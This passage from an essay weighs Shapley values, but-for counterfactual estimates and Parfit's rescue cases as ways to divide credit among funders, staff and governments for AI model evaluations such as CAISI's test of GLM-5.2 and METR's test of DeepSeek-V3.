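Manheim's critics objected that a share of credit is a poor guide to what to fund. One of them, commenting on Manheim's post, added numbers to his vaccine example, with success worth 8 and each attempt costing 2. The expected net gain would be 4 − 2 = 2 with one team, 6 − 4 = 2 with two, and 7 − 6 = 1 with three. With three teams, each has a positive Shapley value of ⅓, so all three would go ahead if they decided by Shapley value. A team that used but-for reasoning and knew the other two were committed would stay out, because joining would lower the total net gain by 1. The same would happen with three evaluators deciding whether to test the same Moonshot model.

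Another commenter answered that a positive Shapley value shows only that taking part is better than doing nothing, and that a sensible team would compare taking part with its other options. This is correct, but a team whose only alternative is to do nothing would still join, and the total would still fall. The critic's own solution was for the teams to agree on how many should try, which would also work for Alice and Bob.

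Manheim later conceded that Shapley values were the wrong tool for this and said he had edited the post. He did not accept the critics' advice to estimate but-for effects better, which he thought amounted to telling people to get the right answer. He has a point, because a funder can rarely predict how a government will respond to a grant. But calculating Shapley values takes even more guesswork. With four parties there are 15 possible groups, and someone has to estimate what each would have achieved. For CAISI, nobody has observed the community trying to test Chinese models without any government programme.

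The other objection, raised by one of Manheim's critics, is that the method weighs each of those imaginary groups regardless of how likely the parties are to cooperate. The community's 0.25 is an average, and half the weight goes to the order in which the community joins first, when the government is doing nothing. If the government was always going to act, it seems odd to give that case any weight, let alone half.

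We can see how much this matters by replacing the fixed weights with a probability. If the government has a chance *p* of acting whatever the community does, the community's expected contribution is:

p × 0.3 + (1 − p) × 0.2

At p = 0.5 this is 0.25, the same as the Shapley value. At p = 0.9 it is 0.29, and at p = 1 it is the but-for credit of 0.3. So with two parties, the Shapley value equals the but-for estimate when the other party has a 50% chance of acting. That would be a strange assumption for the Trump administration's tests of Chinese models.

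The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested a compromise, which both sides in the replies to Manheim cite with approval. He would apply Shapley values only among parties whose decisions are still "live" and treat anyone already committed as part of the background. If the government is in the background, only the additional 0.3 is left to divide, and the funder and staff get 0.15 each. If only one party is live, its Shapley value equals its but-for credit.

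Manheim replied that a large funder's partners are nearly always live, because they will adjust next year's budget to what the funder did this year. Whether that holds depends on the government. British ministers were still deciding in 2023 what their taskforce should become, and they listened to people from the community, among others, so it makes sense to treat the ministers as live. In 2025 the White House directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, largely for commercial and political reasons, and it would probably have done so whatever safety funders did, so for the test of GLM-5.2 the US government is closer to background.

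Shapley values can also credit people who did nothing. In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a post worth 100 units and three equally good applicants with nothing else to do. The organisation gets 75 units and each applicant gets 8.3, including the two it turned down. This method is useful for the government posts that safety researchers filled, since an appointee with two equally good rivals gets no but-for credit despite having done the job. It is harder to explain why the rejected candidates should get the same amount, or why a security firm that dropped its plan to test Kimi K3 should share the credit for CAISI's work. We could leave such people out of the calculation, but then the appointee's share would rise to half only because we changed who was counted.

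### Parfit's objection to dividing credit

Some philosophers think that dividing credit is a mistake. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) used two rescue cases to criticise what he called the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each person who helps to produce a benefit produces an equal part of it.

In the first rescue, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. Four others are ready to do it, and you could either join them or save ten people alone elsewhere. If you join, your share is a fifth of the hundred lives, or twenty, so the view tells you to join. But the miners will survive without you, so the ten people elsewhere would die unnecessarily. In the second rescue, you are one of only four possible rescuers, all of whom are needed, and you could save fifty people elsewhere instead. Your share is now twenty-five lives, so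 the view tells you to save the fifty, and the hundred miners die.

Parfit concluded that you should do whatever results in people benefiting most, no matter how many others are also part of the cause. If four rescuers are all needed to save a hundred people, each can say that they save a hundred lives, with the help of the others. The credits add up to 400, but Parfit doesn't see this as an objection, because nobody needs to add them up to decide what to do. He also accepted that a person can benefit someone as a remote part of the cause. On his view, if a test would not have happened without a funder's grant, the funder can claim the whole difference the grant made to the test, even if the grant went through METR first.

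The Shapley value is more sophisticated than an equal split, and its defenders can make it pass Parfit's tests by crediting every possible group with the best it could achieve, including your chance to save ten people alone. In the first rescue, you add 10 lives if you arrive first, second or third, and 100 if you arrive fourth. When you arrive last, you add 10 if you go elsewhere and nothing if you join the rescue.

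go elsewhere: (10 + 10 + 10 + 100 + 10) / 5 = 28

join the rescue: (10 + 10 + 10 + 100 + 0) / 5 = 26

The rule now gives the right answer, but only because 110 people survive in one case and 100 in the other. The difference of 2 is those ten lives divided by five people. Anyone who can do this calculation already knows which choice saves more lives and doesn't need the shares. Someone replying to Manheim made the general point that Shapley values add up to the value of the whole outcome, so a person who wants the best outcome can look at that total directly.

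Parfit also addressed cases like that of Newton and Leibniz. He argued that if two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither makes a difference, but both act wrongly because together they kill him. To exclude bystanders, he assigned the effect to the smallest group whose members would all have had to act differently to prevent it. If CAISI and a security firm had both run the same test, they would together be responsible for the result. Parfit's rule doesn't determine how much credit each should get, and he admitted that the smallest group isn't always unique. For example, if five people stand on a platform that needs four, several different groups of four would have been enough.

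Philosophers and donors still argue about this. The blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) accuses the philosopher Leif Wenar of the error Parfit described. Wenar asked whether a donor deserves all the credit for saving a Malawian boy's life when other people invented the bed net and the boy's mother chose to use it. The post replies that if credit were divided this way, paying a person to deliver medicine would be half as good as paying for a robot to deliver it, because only the person would share the credit. A reader commented that Wenar was asking how to share credit fairly, whereas Parfit was asking how to choose between actions.

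Parfit's rescue examples show that nobody should choose a grant by its share of the credit, but they don't justify three organisations each reporting the same test as wholly their own and leaving readers to add up the total.

### Choosing a measure by purpose

A funder deciding on its next grant should use a but-for estimate. Suppose METR asks a foundation for money to test DeepSeek's next model. The foundation should estimate the chance of a comparable test with and without the grant. If the grant would raise that chance from 0.5 to 0.7, the estimate is 0.2. If the foundation cares about DeepSeek's own behaviour, it should multiply this by the effect of a test on the company, as in the chain formula. Now that METR has commitments of around $71 million, one more grant might make almost no difference to whether it runs a particular test, however important earlier grants were. A safety funder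 considering paying for a new cyber benchmark for CAISI should first ask whether CAISI would otherwise use one nearly as good.

Two funders who are both necessary can each count the full 0.2 in their own calculations. They should check with each other first, since Parfit thought that people who could do better as a group ought to look for ways to do so. They should not publish the two figures in a way that encourages readers to add them.

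Shared credit suits a track record that several bodies report, where the test has already happened and the shares must add up to one test. For CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, scaling the example's values of 0.25 and 0.65 to add up to one gives the community 28% and the government 72%. If the community's funder and staff report separately, they get 14% each. METR's test of DeepSeek-V3 needed both METR's staff and its donors, and neither would have achieved anything without the other, so each side gets half. If safety funders had supplied 40% of the money, an invented figure, they would get 20% of the credit and the general philanthropies would get 30%. The community's total would then be 70%, because METR's staff also belong to the community on the narrow criterion.

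Even this leaves out DeepSeek, which published the weights, and the company that hosted the model. Counting them as necessary would cut everyone else's share, so the organisations that report a track record have to agree on the list of parties beforehand and use the same one each time. The shares also ignore effort. METR hired experts to attempt its tasks, while the host only had to keep a server running, but they would get equal shares if both were indispensable. Many organisations would do better to list each test once, with the names of everyone involved and no percentages. The joint test of Kimi K3, for instance, would have a single entry naming both institutes instead of a separate entry in each institute's record.

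A plain account of who did what is more useful than either number for a history of how testing spread. It can include people whose contribution made no difference, such as a benchmark author who could easily have been replaced, and its writer can use contribution analysis to check each step against rival explanations.

| Purpose | METR's test of DeepSeek-V3 | CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
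| Next grant: but-for estimate | A new grant raises the chance of a similar test from 0.5 to 0.7: enter 0.2 | Community's effect on the chance of a similar test: 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, entered once for the funder and staff together |
| Track record: shared credit | METR 50%, safety funders 20%, other donors 30% | Government 72%, community 28% |
| History: narrative | DeepSeek published the weights and another company hosted the model. METR, whose leaders came mostly from safety work, ran 83 tasks with money from safety funders and general philanthropies | The White House asked for evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI ran the test with public money, a university's cyber benchmark and British software |

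The numbers in the first two rows are illustrative. Each row is for a different reader, so the same test can appear in every row. But nobody should add figures from different rows, or add one organisation's but-for estimate to another's.
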